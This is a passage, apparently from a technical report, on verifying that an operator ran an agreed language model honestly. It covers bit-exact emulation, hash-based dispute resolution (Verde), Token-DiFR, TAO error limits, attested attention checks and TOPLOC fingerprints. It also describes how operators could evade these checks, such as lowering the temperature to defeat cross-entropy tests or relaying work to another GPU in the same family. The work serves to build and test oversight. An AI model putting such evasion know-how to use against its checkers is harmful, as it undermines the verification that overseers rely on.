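These figures understate how much RepOps would slow a commercial service. RepOps supports only FP32 because it needs hardware that follows IEEE 754, and Arun and colleagues found that GPUs follow that standard less widely for 16-bit numbers. They therefore compared RepOps with ordinary FP32 software, but most operators use 16-bit formats. Zhu and colleagues found that FP32 takes several times as long as those formats, because tensor cores do not multiply full FP32 inputs. RepOps adds a further delay. It also runs on only one GPU, so it can't yet handle models that need several.

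Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with an earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, which does not control the order of addition. The operator computes in FP64, which has 53 significant bits, and then rounds to FP32. Two chips usually round the same way because their small differences are in digits that the rounding removes. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that the chips might round it differently, the operator records which way it rounded and the checker rounds the same way. The method slows training by 20 to 40 per cent, and the records take up 18 megabytes per training step for a model with 1.5 billion weights. It also assumes, without a guarantee, that errors never grow beyond the extra digits.

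### Imitating the GPU in software

RepOps and the single-GPU rule both constrain the operator. With an emulator, the operator can keep using its fast kernels, and the work shifts to the checker, who runs a program that rounds every operation exactly as the operator's chip does.

NVIDIA does not publish the full details of how its tensor cores add, so Badash and colleagues worked them out by experiment. To learn which terms the circuit adds together first, they tested every subset of the running total and the 16 products. They filled each subset with huge numbers that cancel to zero and made all the other terms tiny, then repeated the instruction with zeros in place of the huge numbers. If the circuit adds the subset on its own, the huge numbers cancel before they meet the tiny ones, so the two results match. Otherwise the huge numbers make the tiny ones fall outside the window, and the results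 differ. Apart from single terms, the only subset that gave matching results on the A100 was the running total with the first eight products.

In other tests, the experimenters measured the window by having the circuit add 1, −1 and a small third product, which they made smaller each time. On the A100, the third product still appeared in the sum down to 2⁻²⁴. A product equal to three quarters of 2⁻²⁴ gave a sum of zero, so the circuit drops extra bits instead of rounding them.

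Badash and colleagues then wrote a simulator that runs on CPUs. It matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices and also reproduced products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each of these large products takes 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, depending on the simulated GPU and the number format. At that speed, the feed-forward matrix multiplications in one pass of Qwen3-4B over 8,000 tokens would take more than four hours. The simulator covers only matrix multiplication, and they left its use in a complete model for later work.

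Cankaya built an emulator for a complete model, Qwen3-4B. Besides the tensor cores, it has to reproduce several other parts of the computation.

- **Special functions.** He ran the GPU's instructions on every possible input and stored the results. The table for the exponential takes up four gigabytes, but a checker who has it no longer needs the GPU.
- **Writes to memory.** The emulator rounds FP32 totals to BF16 at every point where the GPU does.
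- **Attention.** The attention kernel adds each block of text to a total already in progress. That total sets the window for the next products, so the emulator cannot start each block from zero.
- **The compiler.** The program that translates the kernels for the GPU sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. It also replaces some divisions with multiplications by a reciprocal.
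- **The choice of kernel.** The source code of cuBLAS is secret and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernel it picks for which matrix. He therefore asked the library which kernel it would use for each shape, and saved the answers in a catalogue. The emulator needs only four patterns of addition to cover the kernels in it.

He compared the emulator with real GPUs at many points inside the model. In the feed-forward block, it matched every intermediate number on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers for a 4,000-token text on an A100. He also stacked the blocks into a complete forward pass, which matched the A100 exactly, but he reports no such pass for the other chips.

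These results used CUTLASS, a kernel library whose source code NVIDIA publishes. Ordinary software uses cuBLAS, which sometimes adds in a different order. On the L40, for example, 71 per cent of the numbers in one matrix product differed between the two libraries for a text of 256 tokens, usually by one or two units in the last digit. With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at every length tested, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. One mismatch remained on the H100, where the emulator got 37.9 per cent of the numbers in one matrix product wrong at 100 tokens because cuBLAS had used an unpublished kernel from the nvjet family.

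Cankaya calls this an edge case because it disappears for texts longer than about 250 tokens. It may matter more for decode, where each request adds only one row to the matrices and a batch rarely has 250 requests. His published tests cover only passes over whole texts.

The emulator also covers only NVIDIA chips. According to Cankaya, the matrix circuits of two generations of AMD chips have been modelled in the same way (by Xie and colleagues and by Khattak and Mikaitis), so an AMD version should be possible. He also inspected the code of a mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but he has not built a version for that model.

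### Computing in integers

Integer addition does not round, so the order of the additions does not change the result as long as every total fits in its storage. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested whether this is enough for different chips to produce the same results. They ran image classifiers on Raspberry Pi boards, which are small computers, with ARM processors of different generations.

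The tested networks store weights and activations as eight-bit integers and add their products in a 32-bit total. No product exceeds 2¹⁴, so the total can hold about 131,000 of them without overflowing, and the largest sums in these networks have only 2,048 products. Between layers, the software rescales each total and rounds it to an eight-bit integer. It handles each total separately, so the order in which it processes them doesn't affect the results.

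The integer quantization in most language models does not guarantee exact agreement between different processors, because the GPU usually converts the stored weights back to floating-point numbers before it adds the products.

In one test, a small classifier ran on a single chip with two different software libraries. In FP32, the libraries gave different outputs for all 1,000 images, though the predicted class never changed. With eight-bit integers, every output was identical across the two libraries and across four boards with three types of processor. To find the reason, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted only the input image to integers and left the rest in FP32. The first layer's outputs then matched exactly, but the next matrix layer's did not, so exact agreement requires converting the numbers back to integers between layers.

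The outputs of two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, matched across two processors that use different instructions for integer multiplication. The test covered 500 images per model, and in a sample of 50 images every intermediate result also matched.

Integer arithmetic speeds up inference for the operator. On the newer processor, ResNet50V2 ran about five times as fast with integers as in FP32. But the integer version is a different model, and it chose a different class from the FP32 version for 8.0 per cent of images with MobileNetV2, 6.8 per cent with ResNet50V2 and 2.7 per cent with the small classifier. These figures measure disagreement, not lost accuracy, since some of the new answers may be right. With the small classifier, the changes were mostly on images that the FP32 version classified with low confidence. Two states could adopt an integer model as their AI verifier,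 but they would have to test the integer version itself rather than the FP32 original.

Integer arithmetic can still give different results on different processors. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, a common instruction adds two products and stores the result in 16 bits, which hold at most 32,767. If the products are 200 × 90 and 210 × 90, the sum is 36,900, and the processor stores 32,767 instead. The answer then depends on which products the software pairs, so order matters, as it does in floating-point addition. Newer Intel processors have an instruction that adds directly into 32 bits and avoids this.

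These experiments did not include a language model or a GPU. A transformer also needs exponentials for attention and square roots for normalisation, which an integer version would have to approximate. The integer version of a language model's computation in *Seal, Then Sample* was very slow, but it was built for a cryptographic proof, not for speed.

### From a hash to the first different step

Once honest runs agree in every bit, the operator can store and report a hash of a few bytes instead of every activation. Cankaya suggests hashing a single activation, such as the one for the last token in the last layer. Nearly all the earlier arithmetic feeds into it, so a change almost anywhere would change the hash. The checker repeats the computation and compares hashes.

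Comparing hashes shows that two results differ but not who is wrong. Someone with a large computer could rerun the whole model and decide, but the two states may not trust anyone who has one. Arun and colleagues designed their procedure, Verde, for a referee with very little computing power, adapting a 2013 idea by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. If two parties start from the same point and finish with different results, there must be a first step where their results differ, and the referee needs to repeat only that step.

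This method is described mainly for training, but it works the same way for inference. Suppose the page of findings took 600 forward passes to generate. The first state reports NO, the second state's re-run ends in YES, and a small treaty office acts as referee.

1. Each state sends a hash of its final result. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. Each state sends the hashes that it saved after every 30th pass. The referee finds the last pair that match and the first that differ, for instance after pass 90 and pass 120.
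3. Both states repeat passes 91 to 120 and send a hash for each. The referee finds the first pass that differs, say pass 97.
4. For pass 97, each state lists every operation in a fixed order. The entry for an operation names its type and its connections to other operations, and includes hashes of its inputs and outputs. The states send a hash of each entry.
5. The referee checks that the entries combine into the hash that the same state sent for pass 97. This stops a state from changing its story halfway through.
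6. The referee finds the first entry that differs and asks both states to reveal it.

A Merkle tree combines the entries by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. A party can later prove that an entry belongs to the tree by revealing only a few hashes. The referee's next step depends on where the two entries differ.

- **The operation or its connections.** One state may have skipped a layer. The referee compares both entries with the agreed description of the model.
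- **An input.** If the input is a set of weights, each state must prove that its hash belongs to the agreed weights. A state that ran a retrained copy could not do so. If the input came from an earlier operation, both states have already agreed on that operation's entry, and the referee looks up the output hash there.
- **Only the output.** The referee obtains the inputs, checks them against the agreed hashes, and repeats this one operation.

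The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that the model needs, according to Arun and colleagues. In the example, the two states repeat 30 of 600 passes, or 5 per cent. In a longer computation they can narrow the search over more rounds. If they save N hashes in each round, the share of the work they repeat is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With N = 20 this is about 5.3 per cent, and with N = 100 about 1 per cent. A larger N requires more storage, since the parties keep the saved states as well as their hashes. When training a model with eight billion weights, 20 saved states take up a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take up a few terabytes.

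The procedure takes at least twice as much computation as running the task once, because two parties have to run it. A cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times as much. The guarantee holds only if at least one party is honest. If both report false results, the referee will expose one and accept the other's.

Verde depends on exact agreement. If two honest states used different GPUs without RepOps or an emulator, the first differing entry would be the first harmless rounding difference, and the referee would rule against whichever state's chip did not match its own. The referee must also reproduce the agreed arithmetic. A simulator like the one by Badash and colleagues would suit the referee, which repeats only one matrix multiplication and can wait a minute for the result. No one has yet combined Verde with such a simulator. Other systems settle disputes by limiting how much error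 each operation may add, so they don't need identical bits.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for the two states. If only the output differs, the referee has to see the operation's inputs, which are activations that the model computed from secret laboratory records.

### Rounding errors as a signature

The rounding differences that prevent a comparison can also reveal how the operator computed a result. Suppose an operator reports running a request on an A100 in a batch of four. If the checker repeats the computation under those conditions and gets different bits, something in the report is false. The operator may have used another chip, changed a kernel, or added unreported requests to the batch. Cankaya regards this check as a way to expose hidden computation.

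It also gives a reason not to use batch-invariant kernels, which make results easier to repeat. With these kernels, the output is the same whether the batch holds four requests or forty, so a checker can't use it to detect hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose output depends on the batch size, so that the checker can test the batch size.

In his own batch tests, a change of batch size did not always leave a signature. Neighbouring batch sizes sometimes matched in decode, and batch size made no difference to long prompts in prefill. An extra request alongside a long document would therefore leave no trace in prefill. When he replayed decoded text in prefill on an A100, the effect of a wrong batch size was no larger than the difference between two types of GPU, so a checker would have to replay in decode or emulate decode exactly.

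The signature does not always identify the chip either. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) propose using it to identify GPUs in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Their tests send a GPU random puzzles that need data held in its memory, and time the answers. To stop the owner from passing the puzzles to a different kind of machine, the GPU first runs a fixed set of matrix operations in several batch shapes. A hash of the rounding errors becomes a key that scrambles the puzzle data. A different type of GPU would produce different errors, and therefore a wrong key and a wrong answer.

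Monfared and colleagues argue that the errors identify a GPU model, though not an individual GPU. This is too strong, since Cankaya got identical activations from two versions of the H100 and from the H200. The errors can show at most that the chip belongs to a family with the same arithmetic, used with the same software. Monfared and colleagues accept that an owner could still pass the work to another GPU in that family. They describe the fingerprint as "not a secure binding" and state that none of their measurements are cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly.

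Emulators weaken the signature further. If a program on an ordinary processor can reproduce an A100's errors, a matching result shows that someone carried out the A100's arithmetic, but not that they used an A100. The key is also weak evidence, because a fixed set of operations always gives the same key, which an owner could compute once on a borrowed GPU and reuse. A deadline would help because emulation is slow, and the method by Monfared and colleagues relies mainly on timing. In their experiments, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the puzzle data was outside the GPU's memory. But they have not yet set formal thresholds for particular chips or measured how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest owner.

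## Comparing results within a tolerance

If the second state has neither the first state's GPUs nor an emulator for them, it has to judge whether rounding could have caused any differences that appear when it re-runs the inference that produced the page of findings. It can compare the tokens of the finished text, or the numbers that each operation inside the model produced.

### Rounding or another computation

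Karvonen and colleagues treat the decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the operator followed the agreed specification (the model, number format, sampling settings and seed) and every difference comes from rounding. The alternative, H₁, is that the operator did something else, such as running different weights. The checker replays the text, reduces the differences to one score S, and flags the text if S exceeds a threshold τ.

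To choose τ, the checker needs a calibration set of outputs that trusted machines produced under the specification. The scores of these outputs show how far apart honest runs can be. Suppose five honest texts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, while five texts from a copy of the model with coarser weights score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

With a threshold of 4.5, the checker catches all five faulty texts but also flags the honest text that scored 7. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest texts it flags, is therefore 20 per cent. Raising the threshold to 7.5 reduces this rate to zero but lets two of the five faulty texts pass.

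The AUC (area under the curve) describes how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, the faulty text scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

A treaty office that tests 100 texts a year with a false-positive rate of only 1 per cent has a 63 per cent chance of accusing an honest state at least once that year. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also report a restricted AUC, which counts only thresholds that flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches.

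### A margin for each token

Their method, Token-DiFR, starts from forced replay with a shared seed. At each position, the checker has the reported token t* and the token t̂ that its own model would have picked with the same Gumbel noise. The margin measures by how much the reported token lost:

margin = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*])

Here ℓ stands for the checker's logits, T for the temperature and g for the noise. If the two tokens are the same, the margin is zero.

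In the earlier example with three candidates, the totals of logit and noise were 2.172 for "normal", 1.814 for "routine" and 0.867 for "unusual". The margin is 0 if the operator reported "normal", 0.358 if it reported "routine" and 1.305 if it reported "unusual". Rounding that moves each logit by at most 0.01 can change the gap between two totals by at most 0.02, which is too little to explain a report of "routine" or "unusual".

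Many services exclude unlikely tokens before sampling, for instance by keeping only the 50 most probable. If the checker's calculation excludes the reported token, the margin is infinite. The method caps each margin before averaging over a batch of tokens, so that a single odd token can't dominate the average.

The formula works only for Gumbel-Max sampling. For other methods, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the checker add small random errors to its logits, repeat the operator's sampling procedure about 1,000 times, and count how often it returns the reported token. They did not test speculative decoding, which would also require a record of how the server chose each token.

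### What the token test detects

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model generated up to 512 tokens per prompt for 2,000 prompts. The reference set-up used vLLM on one H200 with BF16 and a temperature of 1. The honest alternatives used A100s, split the matrices across four GPUs, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face Transformers. Each faulty run changed one setting. The checker always replayed the text in one pass with the reference set-up. The table below gives the percentage of tokens that matched.

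| Operator's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set-up | 99 | 99 | 99.9 |
| One A100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| KV cache in eight-bit floating point | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Four-bit weights | 92 | 92 | 93 |
| Wrong seed | 76 | 79 | 85 |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one candidate scores so far above the others that the noise rarely changes the choice. A matching token has a margin of zero whatever the operator did, so all the evidence comes from the few mismatches, and the test needs many tokens to collect enough of them.

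The next table gives the restricted AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest pool included vLLM runs on both types of GPU, with and without splitting.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
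| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Karvonen and colleagues say in their summary that the method detects four-bit weights with an ordinary AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. With a false-positive rate below 1 per cent, the AUC at 300 tokens is 0.977. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect four-bit weights or a wrong seed, and 1,000 to 5,000 were typically enough to detect an eight-bit cache.

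A 600-token page of findings would therefore usually be enough to detect a wrong seed or four-bit weights, but not an eight-bit cache. The second state could detect the cache by pooling ten or twenty pages, but the result would then apply to the pages as a group, and an operator who had altered only one of them might escape notice.

The test never detected the change of temperature from 1 to 1.1 in this setting. This change multiplies the noise by 1.1, which changes the winner only where two totals are already close, so the margins stay small. Averaging also makes rare faults harder to detect. In another experiment, the software ignored the logits for 1 per cent of tokens and picked one of the two most probable at random. The average margin did not reveal this fault in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme margins separated it perfectly from honest runs with 10,000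 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend computing several scores at once, since each takes almost no computation after the replay.

### Cross-entropy and the temperature trick

A checker without the seed can use cross-entropy. For one token this is −ln p, where p is the probability that the checker's model gives the reported token. In the three-candidate example, "routine" has a probability of 54.7 per cent and a cross-entropy of 0.60, while "unusual" has a probability of 12.2 per cent and a cross-entropy of 2.10. The checker averages these values over the text. A model with damaged weights more often produces tokens that have a low probability under the checker's model, so its average cross-entropy is higher.

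An operator can bring the average cross-entropy back down by lowering the temperature, which makes the damaged model favour its most probable tokens. In Qwen3-8B, honest runs had an average cross-entropy of 0.37 or 0.38. Four-bit weights raised it to 0.40, and lowering the temperature to 0.89 with those weights returned it to 0.37. This doesn't reduce the Token-DiFR margin, because the checker still applies the agreed temperature and noise at every position. The average margin rose from 0.05 to 0.06. When Karvonen and colleagues tried the attack with Llama 3.1 8B, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

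Many different texts have the same average cross-entropy, so the operator can choose among them. With a fixed seed, nearly every position has one acceptable token, and positions where honest runs disagree usually have only two or three. Cross-entropy also varies with the subject. A list of consecutive numbers scores low and a list of random numbers scores high, even when both are honestly generated. Detecting faults such as quantization takes about five to ten times as many tokens with cross-entropy as with Token-DiFR.

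It was better at detecting the small temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which raised the average from 0.27 to 0.29. Two states could use both scores, but only Token-DiFR is hard to satisfy by adjusting a setting.

### Which differences count as honest

Adding more GPU types and programs to the honest pool hardly affected detection for the two smaller models, but it made detection much harder for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the operator and the checker both used the reference set-up, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature of 1.1. After Karvonen and colleagues added A100s and split matrices to the pool, the temperature change became undetectable. After they added Hugging Face Transformers as well, the eight-bit cache was also hard to distinguish from an honest run.

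In the table of matching tokens, an honest run of this model on an A100 matched 97 per cent of tokens, and a run at the wrong temperature matched 99 per cent. Any minimum share of matches that accepts the A100 run therefore also accepts the run at the wrong temperature.

The run with Hugging Face Transformers was noisier still. Its average margin was 0.06 over the tokens that the checker's filters kept, compared with 0.05 for four-bit weights. The test could still distinguish the two runs, probably in part because the filters excluded 1.14 per cent of the tokens from the four-bit run and 0.24 per cent of those from the Transformers run. Karvonen and colleagues could not say whether the noise came from the mixture-of-experts design or from the software.

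They left this program out of their main honest pool because its differences seemed too large to count as noise, but they add that the user has to decide such questions. The program used the same weights, number format and sampling settings as the reference, so it counted as honest under the written specification. The two states would have to list the GPUs, programs and versions that they accept. A longer list makes it easier for an honest operator to comply but hides larger faults, so a state that planned to cheat would have a reason to argue for one.

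Karvonen and colleagues also describe a simpler way to set the tolerance. The checker makes a known change to one reference set-up, such as switching to an eight-bit cache, and flags only runs that differ from the reference by more than the changed set-up does. This avoids collecting every acceptable set-up, but in this example the checker has to accept runs that use an eight-bit cache.

A large score does not show what caused it. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five commercial services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature zero. Groq's score fell between those of their own BF16 and eight-bit-cache runs, and Silicon Flow's was close to their eight-bit run, as its advertising implied. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the BF16 reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template with a different system message, which probably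 explains much of their gap and is unrelated to the quality of the model. Two states that specified the weights but not the template could accuse each other for the same reason.

### Error limits for single operations

Token scores are an indirect check, because the checker infers an arithmetic fault from its effect on the text. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a tolerance for each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax (the step that turns scores into weights that add up to one). The tested models have between 1,000 and 5,000 such operations. Each operation has two limits, one from rounding theory and one from measurements.

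The theoretical limit starts from the fact that a basic operation in FP32 has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, when the hardware rounds to the nearest number. For a sum of n numbers, the errors can add up to at most

|computed − exact| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. If their absolute values add up to 100, the computed sum can be wrong by at most about 0.024. This limit holds for any order of addition, so a checker can use it without knowing which GPU or kernel the operator used.

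Real errors are much smaller, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and average zero, roughly 4u√(n − 1) can replace γ, and the limit in the example falls to about 0.0015. Each sum then stays within this limit with a probability of at least 99.93 per cent. A single matrix product can contain millions of sums, so an honestly computed result could in principle exceed the limit somewhere.

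To set the measured limit, Yao and colleagues ran each model on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100. They compared the output of every operation between each pair of GPUs and recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the 99th percentile. For each percentile, they took the largest value across all pairs and inputs and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. If an operation's largest median difference was 10⁻⁶, for example, the limit on its median difference is 3 × 10⁻⁶. The operation must stay within its limit at every recorded percentile.

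The differences between GPUs averaged about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. In the two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, they were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. For example, most of the measured errors in Qwen3-8B were between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the theoretical limits were 10⁻³ to 10⁻². The measured errors were much closer to the limits in ResNet-152, an image classifier.

Yao and colleagues saw no steady growth of error with depth. Zhu and colleagues did, but they measured the error of low-precision runs rather than the difference between FP32 runs.

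These FP32 figures have limited relevance to a commercial service, which would normally use 16-bit numbers. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by up to 0.4 per cent, so the measured limits would have to be much wider. The theory would also need to change, because it assumes rounding to the nearest number, while the tensor cores that do most 16-bit arithmetic drop surplus bits.

### Narrowing a dispute within the tolerance

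Verde finds the first operation whose hash differs, which works only if honest parties get identical results. Yao and colleagues keep the same search but check whether the results differ by more than the measured limits.

1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, along with the measured limits.
2. The operator runs the model and publishes a hash that covers the input, the output and the equipment. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands.
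3. A checker re-runs the model. If the difference exceeds the limits, it opens a dispute, and the operator divides the operations into consecutive slices and publishes hashes of the numbers that enter and leave each slice.
4. The checker recomputes the slices and names the first one whose output exceeds the limits. By doing so, it accepts the operator's numbers for everything before that slice.
5. The operator divides the named slice again, and the two continue until one operation remains.

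Step 4 keeps small differences between honest runs from accumulating during the search. Both sides compute the last operation from the operator's own inputs, so only the rounding in that operation separates their results. With two slices per round, the search took 13 rounds for Qwen3-8B. With twelve slices per round, a search in BERT-large took about three rounds instead of eleven.

The checker then chooses how to settle the dispute. If any number in the output exceeds the theoretical limit, the operator must prove that it doesn't or lose the dispute. If the output is within that limit but outside the measured one, a committee repeats the operation on its own machines and decides by majority vote. The committee applies a much narrower limit, but its verdict is reliable only if most members are honest, and two rival states would have to agree on the members.

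The procedure never raised a dispute in runs of 1,000 honest inputs for each of three models, but for any one model that is still compatible with a real rate of false disputes of about 0.3 per cent. A new GPU or software version can also produce differences outside the old limits, so someone has to repeat the measurements whenever either one changes.

Yao and colleagues report that the settings that make the software repeatable add 0.3 per cent to the ordinary running time of Qwen3-8B. The comparison is with the same model in FP32, not with faster 16-bit inference. In a dispute over one forward pass, the checker does between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much arithmetic as the pass itself. For a long text, the parties would first have to find the disputed pass, as in Verde.

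Two machines can also choose different next tokens, because logits within the tolerance of each other may be ranked differently on each machine. Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for near ties, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. But two honest machines can still classify the same gap differently. If the threshold for a near tie is 0.01, one may compute a gap of 0.0099 and apply the rule, while the other computes 0.0101 and picks the token with the higher logit. Forced replay avoids this problem because the checker can accept either token when the gap is small.

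### Checking attention without repeating it

TAO requires a full re-run before anyone can find a fault. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs less computation and runs alongside the model. An untrusted GPU computes the attention, and a trusted execution environment on the same server's CPU checks each result before using it.

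The test for matrix multiplication uses a secret random vector. Let E be the matrix of unnormalised attention weights, V the matrix of values, and Û the product that the GPU returned. The CPU draws a vector w and checks whether

|E(Vw) − Ûw| ≤ ε

for every row, where ε is the tolerance. If Û really equals EV, the two sides agree whatever w is. The saving comes from multiplying V by w first, since the CPU then only ever multiplies a matrix by a vector. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens and vectors of 128 numbers, computing EV in full takes about 4.6 billion multiplications, and the test takes fewer than 40 million.

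For example, take E with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and V with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). The product has rows (5, 2) and (11, 4). With w = (0.5, −1), both E(Vw) and the correct Ûw are (0.5, 1.5). If the GPU returns 5.001 instead of 5 because of rounding, the first entry of Ûw differs from that of E(Vw) by 0.0005. If it returns 5.05, the difference is 0.025. A tolerance of 0.002 accepts the first result and rejects the second.

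A wrong result can pass by chance if w happens to shrink the error to within the tolerance. Chen and colleagues draw w from a normal distribution, so the probability of this is 2Φ(ε/σ) − 1, where σ is the size of the largest error in any row and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error ten times the tolerance passes one test about 8 per cent of the time, and three tests with independent vectors about 0.05 per cent of the time.

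Softmax needs a different test, because the exponential function is not linear. Chen and colleagues use the fact that the logarithm of a product of exponentials is the sum of the exponents. The CPU raises each exponential to a secret whole-number power, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. With scores of 1 and 2 and secret powers of 3 and 5, the answer should be 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. If the GPU made the second exponential 1 per cent too large, the answer would be about 13.05.

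The tolerances were set at twice the largest residual (the difference left over in a test) measured in honest FP16 runs. The evaluation used Qwen3-14B, with 1,000 honest trials and 1,000 faulty ones for each test in each phase. The tests caught every fault and rejected no honest result. They were 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the computation on the CPU.

These results do not show how well the test would work between two states. Each fault changed randomly chosen numbers by 1 per cent, about 20 times the largest relative rounding error in FP16, or by 0.01 for small numbers. The experiments used only one type of GPU, the H20, so they do not show how wide the tolerance would have to be for several types. The timings compare the method with other verified methods, not with ordinary inference. The CPU must also receive large attention matrices on every pass.

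The second state would not need to see any laboratory records, because the check runs inside the first state's server. But it would have to trust a sealed processor that its rival holds, and Chen and colleagues assume that nobody can break the seal.

### What each level records and costs

The token and operation methods ask different things of the operator and catch different faults.

| | Token-DiFR | TAO | Attention test |
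|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's record | prompt, text, seed and sampling settings | hashes of the input and output, and activations in a dispute | none for an outside checker, but the CPU needs results from every pass |
| Checker's work | one prefill pass over the text | a full re-run, and up to about 1.2 further passes in a dispute | a small test on every attention step |
| Evidence needed | hundreds to thousands of tokens | one faulty operation | one faulty attention result |
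| Detects faults in sampling | yes | only if the parties add rules for choosing tokens | no |
| Main tests | BF16, two GPU types | FP32, four GPU types | FP16, one GPU type |

Token-DiFR is the easiest to introduce, because vLLM already lets users set a seed and the operator does not have to change anything else. It also checks the choice of tokens, so it would catch an operator who ran the right model but replaced its sampled NO with another word, provided the replacement had a large margin and the checker looked at single tokens as well as averages. It cannot detect a fault in the activations that never changes a token.

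Operation limits can catch and locate such a fault in a single pass, but the operator must be able to produce its activations on demand, because comparing results within a tolerance requires the numbers themselves, not just their hashes. In a model with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 BF16 numbers, saving one activation per layer takes about 295 kilobytes for each token, or 1.8 gigabytes for a prompt and answer of 6,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also propose comparing compressed activations, which takes far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR and far less storage than the full vectors.

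## Fingerprints of activations that survive rounding

The second state could test a single page of findings far more precisely if it had the first state's activations, but a full set is gigabytes in size. A cryptographic hash of them is only a few bytes, but it is useless for comparing activations from the first state's H100 with those from the second state's A100, because a single rounding difference changes the hash completely.

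A locality-sensitive hash gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the checker can estimate how far apart two inputs are from their hashes alone. An activation fingerprint is a short summary of this kind. It gives weaker protection against forgery than a cryptographic hash because it is meant to match many similar inputs, whereas finding a second input that matches a given cryptographic hash is infeasible.

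### More evidence from each token

A model's output text is a poor way to identify the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, trained a classifier on the answers to 90,000 prompts to distinguish a Llama model with 13 billion weights from six smaller models. On 10,000 further prompts, it rejected 36.1 per cent of the texts from the Llama model and accepted 58.9 per cent of those from the smaller models.

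Forced replay with a shared seed does much better, but it gets no information from matching tokens, which are the great majority. Activations provide information at those positions too, because changed weights shift most of the thousands of numbers in an activation even when the model chooses the same token.

The obstacle is the size of the activations. In a model with vectors of 4,096 BF16 numbers, the last layer's activations alone take up 49 megabytes for a prompt and answer totaling 6,000 tokens.

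### TOPLOC

Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to shrink this record about a thousandfold. It uses only the last layer, which depends on all the layers before it.

1. While generating text, the operator collects the last layer's activations for 32 tokens, which is 131,072 numbers in a model with vectors of 4,096.
2. It picks the 128 numbers furthest from zero and notes their positions.
3. It finds a polynomial that returns the right number when given each of the 128 positions, and sends the polynomial's coefficients with the text.
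4. The checker replays the text in prefill and picks its own 128 largest numbers.
5. It evaluates the operator's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own numbers.

With the polynomial, the operator does not have to send the positions. For example, with three points instead of 128 and arithmetic modulo 17, the polynomial 3 + 5x + 2x² gives 4 at position 2, 10 at position 5 and 3 at position 6. The operator sends only the coefficients 3, 5 and 2. A checker whose own largest numbers are at positions 2, 5 and 6 recovers all three of the operator's values. If the checker picks position 9 instead of 6, it gets 6, which is unrelated to any activation.

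In the real scheme each coefficient takes two bytes, so 128 of them take 256. Two more bytes hold a divisor that shortens the positions, because 16 bits are too few to number all 131,072 of them. The total is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token. The activations for the same 32 tokens take 262 kilobytes.

Changing one value can change every coefficient, so the coefficients from two honest runs may look unrelated. The checker can see the similarity only by evaluating the polynomial, which still gives the right values at the other 127 positions.

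The comparison treats the two parts of a floating-point number separately. The exponent gives the number's rough size, and the mantissa holds its significant digits, which BF16 stores as a whole number from 0 to 127. TOPLOC sets three thresholds:

- how many of the 128 exponents may differ
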